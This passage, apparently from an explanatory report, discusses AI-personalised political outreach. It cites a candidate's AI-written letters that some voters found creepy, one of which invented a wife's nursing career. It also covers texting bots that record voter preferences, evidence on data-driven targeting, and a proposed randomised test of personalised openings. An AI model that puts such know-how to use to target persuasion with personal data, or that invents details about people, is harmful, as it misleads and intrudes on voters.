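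Using personal details to get attention can also backfire. Government Technology reports that David Kloiber, a candidate, sent voters letters that an AI had personalised using voter files and web searches. Some recipients called them creepy, although Kloiber said most of those people's letters included only basic details, such as their street and the elections they had voted in. One letter thanked a man for his wife's service as a nurse, though she had never been a nurse, and he announced that he would vote for a rival "who knows me".

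Campaigns are collecting better data. NPR reports that texting bots record what each voter wants and that campaigns use this to shape later messages. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) expects the data AI companies gathered in 2026 to help them aim future ads at very specific audiences.

Few studies have measured whether detailed personal data gets more people to listen to an AI persuader. Social media feeds that use such data can hold people's attention, but those people have already opened the app. Matching advertisements to personality raised clicks in one of Matz and colleagues' Facebook campaigns but not in another. No published experiment appears to have tested whether personal data helps an AI choose a better moment to approach someone.

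A campaign could easily run the missing test, because it can count replies automatically. It would randomly send some voters a good general opening and others an opening based on their file. Reliably detecting an increase in the reply rate from 0.9% to 1.0% would take about 150,000 people in each group, far fewer than the 1.1 million who received texts in Wisconsin. To test timing, the campaign could send everyone the same opening, either on a random day or on the day the software chose for them.
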